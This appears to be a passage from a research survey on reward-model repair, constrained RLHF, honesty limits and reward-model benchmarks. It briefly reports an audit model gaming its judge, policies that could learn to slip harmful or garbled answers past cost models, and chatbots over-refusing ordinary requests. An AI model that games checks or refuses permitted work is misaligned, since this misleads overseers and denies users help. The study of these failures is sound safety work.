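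The researchers searched for failures around only the 5% of training pairs that they considered most influential, added the failures to the data and retrained the reward model. This increased the Helpful-Harmless training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas a rival method needed 340,296. They then tested the reward models on answers with added wordiness, repeated harmful words, misspellings or capital letters. These changes reduced accuracy less on average after the repair, although capital letters reduced it slightly more than before.

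Making the reward model more robust slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the failures alone cut its BeaverTails accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing, so a repair needs to train on the original data as well as the new failures.

Pathmanathan and Huang also used the repaired reward model to choose the best of 16 answers and to train policies with reinforcement learning and DPO. A model from Google's Gemini family rated the resulting BeaverTails answers as harmful as before or slightly less harmful, and readability stayed about the same. Answers from both trained policies varied slightly less in meaning. These safety results are modest but encouraging, and they come from policies that ordinary methods keep close to the reference policy.

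That closeness may be essential, because a reward model that no longer penalises misspelled refusals will also accept misspelled text more often. Pathmanathan and Huang explain that the trained policies don't start producing such text because the KL penalty keeps them near a reference policy that rarely does. Training with a diversity reward but without a strong KL penalty would remove this protection, and the policy could easily make its answers differ by garbling them. Repairing false negatives could then make diversity training worse unless developers add a separate check for readability.

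A repair can also shift scores overall. In Pathmanathan and Huang's examples, the score of one refusal rose from −11.8 to 5.7 and that of one harmful answer rose from −13.4 to −4.8. The refusal's lead grew from 1.6 to 10.5 points, but a threshold of −5 would have rejected both before the repair and would accept both afterwards. Shihab and Afrin likewise found that their repair raised the scores of both correct and corrupted solutions, though it separated them better. Developers must therefore set the threshold again after each repair. MoDA does this automatically if it rescores its reference answers with the repaired model.

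Simple repairs may not fix some flaws. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence, despite earlier efforts to remove them. A simple adjustment inside the reward model corrected some of the flaws they studied, but not others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that fixing a single bias can redirect optimisation pressure, so developers need to search again after every repair.

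### Many failures or many kinds of failure

If developers use a diversity-trained policy as an auditor, its reward has to favour the differences that matter. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PROBE* with an AI agent that books flights. They wrote 20 rules for the agent, such as quoting prices only in dollars and asking for confirmation before a booking. A small language model played the customer and earned a reward when the agent broke a rule.

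In the main version, the auditor got full credit the first time a given rule was broken in a conversation, half credit the second time and none after that. In another version, it got a general reward, which was the same for any violation, and relied on a GFlowNet, which samples in proportion to reward, to find variety. With the same training algorithm, the per-rule credit exposed violations of nine rules and the general reward only seven, though the general reward produced more violations in total. An auditor can therefore vary its conversations and still keep finding the same few faults.

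A difference of two rules is small, and Mishra and colleagues trained each version only once. Training an auditor at all had a clearer benefit. Their best auditors exposed 11 of the 20 rules, compared with seven for a larger untrained model and one for a fixed script. But a simulated customer who tried to book a flight exposed 12, because completing a booking made more of the rules apply. Over 90% of the agent's actions during the audits were flight searches, so many rules about bookings never came up. An audit of a language model should therefore include ordinary requests carried through to the end as well as unusual ones.

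### Failures that the labels miss

A search can identify failures only if they are labelled. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer with little computation, which let Shihab and Afrin test 4,815 edited solutions to GSM8K problems for each scoring rule. No program can check medical advice or a claim about a living person this way. Their results show that search and repair can work when labels are reliable, but not that they work for honesty.

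PROBE shows that poor labels can lead to reward hacking in the audit itself. During training, a language model judged whether the agent had broken four of the rules. Two researchers later labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed on one. The judge matched their verdict in 40% of cases and reported violations in 77%, while the researchers found them in 20%. One auditor learned to exploit the judge. Its reported violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a precise check of the agent's actions confirmed none of them. Replacing the judge with fixed checks lowered the best result from 12 rules to 11 and did not change the ranking of the methods.

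False alarms waste effort, but overlooked failures are worse because they leave the blind spot in place. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the 70B reward model, human judges confirmed 83% of the failures, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. The reward model and Llama 405B belong to the same model family, so they may share some errors. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) raises the same concern about its own model judges. The paper's method covers only five biases chosen in advance, such as length and bold text, none of which concerns truth.

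Adv-RM doesn't need a list of flaws, but it misses any answer that both reward models overrate. Disagreement between reward models is also a poor predictor of the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 for answers that Adv-RM produced but only −0.05 for answers from the starting policy. Adv-RM could therefore easily miss a fluent falsehood that resembles an ordinary answer.

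REFORM takes its labels from preference data, which can be wrong about safety in a different way. In one of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples, both answers in a pair comply with a harmful request, but one is labeled as preferred. A search that relies on this label will not count that answer as a failure.

Supporters of auditing can reply that the labels only have to be better than the reward model's scores. A reward model must score hundreds of thousands of answers quickly during training, while an expert who audits a few hundred can look up sources and spend an hour on each. An archive helps by giving the expert one example from each region instead of many copies of the same mistake. *RewardExplainer* (2026) suggests that a small sample can be useful. It used 50 pairs of answers to identify six possible flaws in a reward model, including a preference for polished or prestigious language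 and for numerical statements of uncertainty. Training on examples of these flaws improved three reward models on tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

MAP-Elites needs a label for every candidate, not just those that end up in the archive, because it uses the labels to decide which to keep. In practice, a cheap automatic judge would have to guide the search, with experts checking the results. The experts would catch false alarms, but they may never see an answer that the judge wrongly labels harmless.

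Experts can reduce this risk by also reading a random sample of accepted answers, which lets them estimate how common failures are. An archive of worst cases cannot show this. If they find no bad answers among 3,000 random ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad, provided they would have recognised any bad answer in the sample. The sample must come from the policy that developers intend to release, because training for more variety may lead a policy to give bad answers that it almost never gave before.

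## The view that safety and honesty need constraints of their own

Even a repaired reward model combines tone, detail, safety and honesty into one score, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. In the pasta example, the polished false answer outscores the curt true one, so no threshold can accept the true answer and reject the false one. With a separate honesty check, developers could lower the quality threshold enough to accept both true answers and still reject the false one. Separate limits could therefore make output safer and more varied, because the quality threshold would no longer have to screen out falsehoods.

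Giving safety more weight within a single score is a poor substitute for a separate constraint. Suppose the score is q − w·h, where q is quality, h is harm and w is the weight. An answer with one more point of harm gets the same score if it has w more points of quality. Setting w above the whole range of quality prevents this, but then even a trace of harm, such as a frank mention of a drug's side effects, greatly lowers a good answer's score.

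### Separate labels and separate models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turned this view into a training method that much later work builds on. In one of its examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-structured answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a judge who must pick the better answer overall has to trade helpfulness against harm. The researchers instead asked crowdworkers to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers' agreement rate was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

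The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model r. The harmlessness labels train a cost model c, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Its loss for a pair is

−ln σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − ln σ(s₁ · c(y₁)) − ln σ(s₂ · c(y₂)),

where y₁ is the more harmful answer, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The terms with s give the scale a zero point, because they make σ(c) an estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful. That probability is 50% at a cost of 0 and 5% at a cost of −3.

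An absolute limit on harm needs a zero point, which comparisons alone cannot supply. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, note that a limit relative to a baseline does not need one. MoDA's quality threshold is a relative limit, but relative limits suit safety less well. If all five reference answers to a dangerous request comply with it, a limit based on their scores will accept other answers that comply.

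### Lagrangian training step by step

Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below 0. This is hard to enforce on a neural network because, as Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, explain, it restricts every possible answer. Most methods therefore limit the average cost:

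maximise average r(x, y), subject to average c(x, y) ≤ τ.

The Lagrangian method combines the goal and the limit into one quantity,

average r − λ · (average c − τ).

Training changes the policy to raise this quantity and changes the multiplier λ to lower it. Safe RLHF repeats four steps.

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and both models score the answers.
2. An update to the policy raises (r − λc)/(1 + λ), less a KL penalty. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with λ.
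3. A running average of recent costs gives J, the amount by which the average cost exceeds τ.
4. The multiplier changes by the rule ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J, where α is a small step size.

Suppose a detailed harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. With λ = 0.5, r − λc is 2 for the harmful answer and 1 for the refusal, so training favours the harmful answer. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and the refusal scores higher once λ passes 0.75. When the average cost drops below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

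Dai and colleagues applied this method to the language model Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the others. The share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The limit was only one cause, because the researchers also collected new labels in each round and, from the second round, added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 better isolates the effect of the adaptive multiplier. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and GPT-4 judged even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than the adaptive multiplier.

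At any given moment, however, Lagrangian training still maximises a weighted sum. For a fixed λ, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y))/β).

A high cost makes an answer less likely but never rules it out, and a high enough reward can cancel the cost. The method only finds the weight on cost, relative to reward, that brings the average cost to the limit, much as Moskovitz et al. used multipliers to hold average rewards at their proxy points. Adding such a limit to QEMPO would likewise give probabilities proportional to e^(λ₁r − λ₂c). If harmful answers add helpfulness or variety, the policy gains from raising its average cost to the limit.

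### Average, per-answer and probability limits

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limits on the average from limits on every answer and limits on the probability of a violation. Two invented policies show the difference. Under policy A, 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +9. Under policy B, 96% have a cost of −1 and 4% have a cost of +50. Policy A has the lower average cost (0, compared with 1.04), but policy B produces answers with a positive cost less often.

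| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | met (0.00) | broken (1.04) |
| At most 5% of answers cost more than 0 | broken (10%) | met (4%) |
| No answer costs more than 0 | broken | broken |

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. A stricter limit may not help, since policy A could meet a limit of −3 by lowering the cost of its safe answers to −4.33 and still give the harmful ones 10% of the time. A limit on the probability of violations prevents this but doesn't account for how severe they are.

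Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this trade "safety compensation". They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces c with max(c, 0) in the penalty, so that very safe answers no longer offset unsafe ones. Policy A then has an average of 0.9 instead of 0, and the multiplier keeps rising. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers in the same experiment. They counted an answer as unsafe if the cost model scored it above 0, so these counts leave out harmful answers that the cost model misses.

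*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training prompt its own multiplier. The probability of a refusal must reach a minimum for every harmful prompt and stay below a maximum for every ordinary prompt. A relaxed version lets some prompts miss their limits, with a penalty β that grows with the size of the miss. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The KL divergence measures how much its answers to ordinary instructions changed.

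| Training limit | KL divergence | Answers rated harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Average, set at −0.32 | 0.37 | 53% |
| Average, set at −0.24 | 5 | 78% |
| Each prompt | 0.20 | 96% |
| Each prompt, relaxed with β = 20 | 0.12 | 77% |
| Each prompt, relaxed with β = 10 | 0.09 | 60% |

Moving the average limit from −0.32 to −0.24 produced more harmless answers but changed the ordinary answers far more, and the 78% varied by about 30 points between runs. Limits on each prompt did better on both measures and cut the average violation among the worst 5% of test cases from 0.31 to 0.09. In a separate experiment on ranking documents, tightening the average limit barely affected the largest violations.

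The harmlessness ratings came from the cost model that Dai and colleagues released, which classified 86% of its own test answers correctly, so the 96% is less certain than it looks. A limit on each prompt is also weaker than a limit on each answer, because a model that is very likely to refuse can still occasionally comply. Occasional compliance matters more when a model gives several answers at once. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a set of six contains at least one harmful answer 26% of the time.

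### Stable training and conservative limits

The policy and the multiplier react to each other, which can make training swing back and forth. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this with a simple problem in which two variables push in opposite directions. In the one-dimensional case with unit strength, each step of size α multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so when α is 0.1 the distance grows by 0.5% per step and about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Standard guarantees cover only the average of all the policies during training, not the last policy, which is the one developers release.

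Their remedy takes a trial step with the policy and the multiplier, then uses the result to correct the real step. In an idealised setting, they prove that the last policy converges to the best one that meets all the limits. When the policy is a neural network, they prove that it gets close to that best policy, with a gap that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The proof requires at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin.

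Dhillon and colleagues also found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate. Their alternative calculates each multiplier from the remaining slack, which is how far the average reward lies above its minimum. With k limits, the multiplier is

λ = μ / (k · max(slack, μ²)),

and μ shrinks during training. With two limits and μ = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.05 when the slack is 1 and 5 when the slack is 0.01 or less. They trained LLaMA-7B with seven combinations of minimum scores, from 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness to the reverse. All seven models met their minimums. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts example answers, stayed between 0.804 and 0.820, compared with 0.805 without limits. Learned multipliers overshot the minimums and gave slightly higher perplexities, from 0.822 to 0.825. Developers can therefore change such thresholds at little cost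 to the main task, at least as far as learned scores show. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids learned multipliers altogether by using a fixed penalty.

A policy that meets a limit on its training prompts may still break it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a conservative limit and a final test. During training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below τ. The finished policy then answers m held-out prompts and passes if

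average cost + t · s/√m ≤ τ,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t sets the confidence level. If the policy fails, the method returns "No Solution Found". At 95% confidence with a standard deviation of 3, the average must be 0.50 below τ with 100 prompts and 0.16 below it with 1,000.

This guarantee covers only the average learned cost. If 90% of a policy's answers have a cost of −1.5 and 10% have a cost of +9, the average is −0.45, so the policy would almost always pass a test on 1,000 prompts with a limit of 0. Testing on more prompts shrinks the required margin but doesn't correct the cost model's errors. Chittepu and colleagues also leave out the loss terms that set the cost scale's zero point, which makes any absolute limit hard to interpret.

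The same kind of test can limit the probability of harm directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the example of requiring this probability to be at most 5%. A random sample like the one used for audits can test whether a model meets this limit. If none of 59 sampled answers is harmful, we can be 95% confident that it does.

Latham and Moharrami extend conservative limits to several groups of judges. Their method maximises the average score from one group while guaranteeing another group a minimum average. The guarantee subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger when the policy's answers have features that the comparisons rarely covered. A policy that explores unusual answers would probably need to stay further inside the limit. The proof assumes that the true scores are a linear function of known features. If they are not, more data may not remove the error. Latham and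 Moharrami state that the guarantee does not apply to single prompts, single answers or new kinds of prompts.

### Margins and blind spots that coincide

A cost model is also learned and has its own blind spots. The usual protection is a safety margin. Suppose an answer's true cost equals its score plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An answer that scores exactly at the limit then exceeds it half the time. One that scores 1.0 below the limit, or two standard deviations, exceeds it about 2% of the time. Reducing this to 0.1% requires a margin of 1.55.

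Training against the score breaks these assumptions, because the policy learns to produce answers whose cost the cost model underestimates. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 harmful answers, each with a true cost 0.5 above the limit, and the cost model's errors on them are independent. Each answer has a 0.13% chance of scoring at least 1.0 below the limit, but the chance that at least one does is 74%. If that answer is unusually helpful or different, training can make it common. Every harmful answer that passes this way violates the limit, so the 2% figure no longer applies.

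Systematic errors are worse. If adding a disclaimer lowers an answer's score by 1.5, all 1,000 harmful answers can pass with a margin of 1.0. A margin must be larger than such an error to protect against it.

Adding another check helps only as far as the checks make different mistakes. If two checks each miss 10% of bad answers and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same answers, both miss 10%. In between, the share is

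p² + ρ · p(1 − p),

where p is the rate at which each check misses bad answers and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, both checks miss 5.5%. Even the 1% is an average over a fixed collection of bad answers, and training can lead a policy to concentrate on the ones that pass both checks.

The reward and cost models in Safe RLHF both started from LLaMA-7B and trained on the same questions and answers, so they may share errors. Separating helpfulness from harm also removes some protection, since a reward model trained only on helpfulness favours the full answer to the serial killer question. That leaves only the cost model to catch harmful answers. It classified 96% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only 85% and 86% in the second and third, after the researchers added attacks to the data. A second safety check with a different base model and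 different labels would probably add more protection than a larger margin on the cost model.

### How to specify an honesty constraint

Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories include misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, but not false statements in general. Its cost model would probably score the false pasta answer as harmless. Honesty therefore needs its own definition, which is harder to write than a list of dangerous topics because a sincere mistake is false but not dishonest, and a selection of true facts can mislead. Dhillon and colleagues note that the purpose of the answer matters too, because a scholar wants factual answers and a novelist may want invented ones.

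One option is to require support for factual claims. A checker splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with reliable sources. If the constraint limits the share of unsupported claims, the model can meet it by padding the answer. Adding 16 trivial truths to an answer with one unsupported claim out of four lowers the share from 25% to 5%. Shihab and Afrin found the same weakness in averaging the scores of reasoning steps. Limiting the number of unsupported claims avoids this problem but favours short answers. Either limit can also reject a true claim that the available sources don't mention.

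Another option is calibrated confidence, which means that about 80% of the claims a model makes with 80% confidence should be true. Training can encourage this with the penalty (k − z)², where k is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true, stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33. Calibration is measured over many answers, so it cannot serve as a limit on each one. Also, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not help users tell its true claims from its false ones.

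A third approach lets the model decline to answer and limits the error rate among the answers it gives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why the error rate must be reported together with the answer rate. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right produces far fewer false answers than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. But the second model may be just as good at recognising its own errors, since it might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

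Their experiments show how poorly a reward weight can control honesty. TruthRL, an existing training method, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward a for declining. A model that is right with probability p earns more by answering than by declining if 2p − 1 > a. Raising a from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise the minimum confidence at which it answers from 25% to 75%. But the share of questions answered changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

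Zhang and colleagues instead trained models only for accuracy and used a separate confidence estimate to withhold doubtful answers. Developers can change the confidence threshold without retraining. At the same answer rates as TruthRL, this approach had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average error rate was 26.0%, against 27.4% for TruthRL. The best version used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

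Training for variety could make some confidence estimates less reliable. Semantic entropy, one of the methods in the study, samples several answers and treats disagreement in meaning as a sign of uncertainty. A diversity reward trains a model to give answers that differ in meaning even to questions it can answer correctly, so this method would show high uncertainty on every question. A probe refitted after training would be safer. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, refitting largely preserved a probe's accuracy even where training for accuracy had weakened the model's own confidence signals.

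### Over-refusal and impossible combinations

The easiest way to meet a safety or honesty limit is to refuse. Dhillon and colleagues mention chatbots that declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Unix computer, which means stopping a program. Hounie and colleagues counteract this by setting a maximum on refusals of ordinary prompts. Their model refused every unsafe test prompt, while its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Training with average limits or existing methods lowered the win rate by 9% at the same refusal rate.

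Diversity rewards may also encourage unsafe answers to dangerous requests. Safe answers to these requests are mostly refusals, which resemble one another, so among the answers that pass the cost model, the diversity reward is highest for those least like a refusal. These may include partial compliance that the cost model has missed. Developers could avoid this by switching off the diversity reward for prompts that call for a refusal, but they would first need to identify those prompts reliably.

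Some combinations of limits are impossible to meet. If 20% of prompts call for a refusal and developers cap refusals at 10% of all prompts, at least 10% of prompts must get unsafe answers. Honesty limits can also conflict with a minimum answer rate. When Qwen2.5-7B answered only 15% of the questions on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, it still got about 20% of those wrong with the best method tested. None of the methods tested could meet a 10% error limit at that answer rate.

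Lagrangian training handles limits that can't be met badly, because the multiplier keeps rising. If the average cost stays 0.5 above the limit, the multiplier in Safe RLHF's update rule, with α = 0.01 and a starting λ of 1, grows without bound after roughly 200 updates. Helpfulness then has almost no influence on training. The method from Chittepu and colleagues at least exposes the problem by returning "No Solution Found", while the one from Hounie and colleagues relaxes the limit to find a compromise. That may be acceptable for tone or length, but relaxing a limit on dangerous instructions defeats its purpose.

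### Choosing limits for varied output

For training above a quality threshold, the evidence favours separate safety and honesty checks on each answer over limits on averages. In a method like MoDA, an answer would earn a diversity reward only if it passed the quality threshold, a safety limit and an honesty limit. Neither great variety nor very safe answers to other prompts could then make up for a detected harm. However, any harmful answer the checks missed would earn the full diversity reward. Keeping a KL penalty and a modest diversity weight would reduce this risk, but would also reduce variety.

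A safety margin also rejects some sound answers. Suppose the harm scores of sound answers are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. A limit of 0 accepts 98% of them, while a limit of −1 accepts 84%. The rejected answers are likely to include frank discussions of medicine, crime and other sensitive subjects, so a stricter limit reduces the variety that the training is meant to produce.

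Honesty is easier to control outside the policy, with a confidence threshold that developers can adjust after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also handles the trade-off between reward and safety after training, by adjusting how the model generates text without changing the model itself. Checks at this stage add computing time to every answer, but the policy can't learn to pass them. They protect best if they use different models and data from the training checks.

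None of these experiments combined separate safety or honesty limits with a diversity reward, so the benefit of such limits for varied output is an inference. Testing it would require the same random samples and expert labels as an audit of accepted answers.

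## How well reward models judge safety and honesty near the threshold

Spreading a policy over the accepted set can raise or lower its share of bad answers, depending on where the reward model makes errors. In the counting example, spreading out was riskier when flawed answers were most common near the threshold (case A) and safer when they were most common at the top (case B).

- A ranking error gives a bad answer a higher score than a good one. Any threshold that accepts the good answer then accepts the bad one too.
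- A calibration error leaves the cut-off in the wrong place even though the order is right. In the pasta example, the threshold accepts both polished answers, although the true one scores higher.
- A missing-data error occurs on prompts or answers that the preference data hardly included, where the score may be little better than a guess.

Most published tests measure ranking errors, because these tests need only comparisons between answers.

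### How errors grow away from the training data

A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still mislead a policy that gives different answers. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on this effect:

|average of (r̂ − r*) over the policy's answers| ≤ C · √L.

Here r̂ is the learned score and r* the true reward, both on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution that its training data came from. C is the coverage coefficient, which for a single prompt is

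C = √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π_data)) = √(Σ π(y)² / π_data(y)),

where π_data(y) is the probability of answer y in that distribution. "Coverage" here means how well the preference data covers the policy's answers, not how many failures a search has visited. C is 1 if the policy gives answers in the same proportions as the data. It grows when the policy often gives answers that were rare in the data, and it is infinite if the policy gives answers that the data could never include.

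In the earlier quantilizer example, a tenth of the reference policy's answers pass. The accepted set holds 100 common sound answers and 1,000 rare harmful ones, and the harmful ones together make up one in 10,000 of the policy's answers. Suppose the training data also comes from this policy, and the reward model scores every accepted answer 1, so its only errors are on the harmful answers, which deserve 0. Then L is 0.0001 and √L is 0.01, so the reward model looks almost perfect on its own data.

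| How the policy spreads over the accepted set | C | Limit on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the reference proportions | 3.2 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Flattens them with an exponent of 0.71 | 3.4 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Gives every accepted answer equally often | 91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Spreading outputs evenly above the quality threshold produces each harmful answer about 9,000 times as often as it appeared in the data. An error that affected one answer in 10,000 now affects nine in ten, and the limit is exact.

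Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most a prompt factor times an answer factor. If questions about dangerous topics make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of the prompts that the policy receives, the prompt factor is √(0.1²/0.01 + 0.9²/0.99), or 1.35. If the labelled prompts never include such questions, the prompt factor is infinite, so the proof gives no guarantee.

*VERA* (2026) adapted language models that judge answers, using general preference data with no training objective for safety. The judge with 8 billion parameters improved on all five other parts of a standard test, but its accuracy on safety fell from 81% to 50%. The judge with 14 billion parameters fell from 81% to 57% on safety. Training on other material can apparently erase a judge's existing ability to recognise unsafe answers.

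The limit is more useful as a guide to direction than as a number. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot calculate L from pairwise preferences. Bradley-Terry scores also have no fixed scale from 0 to 1. C can become very large for long answers. If each token multiplied C² by 1.1, C would be about 11 for a 50-token answer and 14,000 for a 200-token one. Tang and colleagues recommend collecting preference data closer to what the policy produces. For diversity training, this would mean labelling the policy's unusual answers as well as its common ones.

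### Refusals are easier to rank than facts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the test that revealed the fall in safety accuracy. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of those areas, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and succeeds only if the good answer gets the highest score. Guessing therefore achieves 25%, compared with 50% on tests that use pairs of answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions that people asked chatbots. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

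| Reward model | Overall | Safety | Factuality | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 96.4 | 74.1 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.7 | 94.2 | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 66.5 | 82.2 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

All 25 models in the main results scored higher on safety than on factuality. The test's design probably explains part of the gap. In the safety area, the good answer declines a request and the three bad ones comply, so a reward model can do well just by recognising refusals. For factuality, the researchers asked language models to put subtle errors into some of the answers, and kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. A high safety score is therefore good evidence that a reward model can tell refusal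 from open compliance, but much weaker evidence that it can detect one dangerous step in an otherwise helpful answer.

The factuality results give a minimum failure rate for any threshold. At 78.5% accuracy, the reward model scores at least one false answer as high as the true one on 21.5% of prompts, so any threshold that accepts the true answer also accepts a false one. On the other 78.5%, false answers score lower than the true one but may still pass the threshold. The test uses deliberately difficult answers, so these figures don't show how often a chatbot's ordinary falsehoods would pass.

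The Ties area comes closest to testing a threshold. Its questions have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and more if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose the seven colours score between 1.0 and 4.0 and the best wrong answer scores 0.5. Picking the highest-scoring answer would always give the same colour, but a threshold of 0.8 would accept all seven colours and reject every wrong answer. A reward model can therefore score some good answers arbitrarily higher than others and still allow a threshold that separates good answers from bad ones. The evidence is limited to 102 questions with simple answers.

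Newer results are similar. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports an overall score of 74.4 for its method with a 32-billion-parameter model. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 62.0% on safety but only 33.7% on factuality, not far above guessing. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for *RewardBench 2* covers 188 systems and lists the benchmark as not saturated. Faulty labels explain little of the remaining error on safety. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six of 450 safety items, fewer than in any other area it reviews. In one, the answer labeled correct refuses to write a television script on copyright grounds.

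Ranking accuracy predicts a reward model's performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they suited the training setup. Performance dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. The drop with different prompts is what one would expect from the coverage coefficient, and a benchmark with fixed answers cannot detect it.

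When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, one preference dataset helped more with safety and another more with factuality. Combining the two gave the best average score. Some of the weakness on facts therefore probably comes from gaps in the training data, which developers can reduce.

### Why a good ranking does not place the cut-off

Bradley-Terry training doesn't set a zero point for each prompt's scores, so a reward model can rank every pair of answers to the same prompt correctly even if no single threshold suits all prompts.

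The scale of the scores also differs between reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. The average score was −30.4 for one model and +16.6 for another, so a threshold chosen for one reward model doesn't carry over to others.

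Setting a threshold for each prompt, as in MoDA, avoids an arbitrary constant but makes the threshold depend on the quality of the reference answers. If all five reference answers repeat the same popular misconception, a fluent response that repeats it will probably pass.

Christian and colleagues also found that scores were more spread out among good answers than among bad ones. Most tokens got low scores, and a few scored far above the rest. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the models became more sensitive to differences between negative words, which were now the suitable answers. The researchers suggest that asking people only which answer is better may leave reward models less sensitive to degrees of badness. That would make a low threshold unreliable, as in case A. But many of the lowest-scoring tokens were slurs or fragments of computer code, which are much worse than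 a typical answer near a quality threshold.

Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well both when the question was about the best thing ever and when it was about the worst. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. Some models scored ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom of the scale, possibly because these words often appear in rejected answers in safety data. A threshold can therefore accept an evasive answer and reject a harmless one that mentions a minority group.

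Checking a cut-off requires judging each answer on its own rather than against other answers. Developers would have to sample answers in narrow bands of score, label each one as safe or unsafe and true or false, and see how the share of unsafe or false answers changes from band to band. A ranking benchmark doesn't provide this information, even if the reward model scores 100% on it.

### Answers of similar or disputed quality

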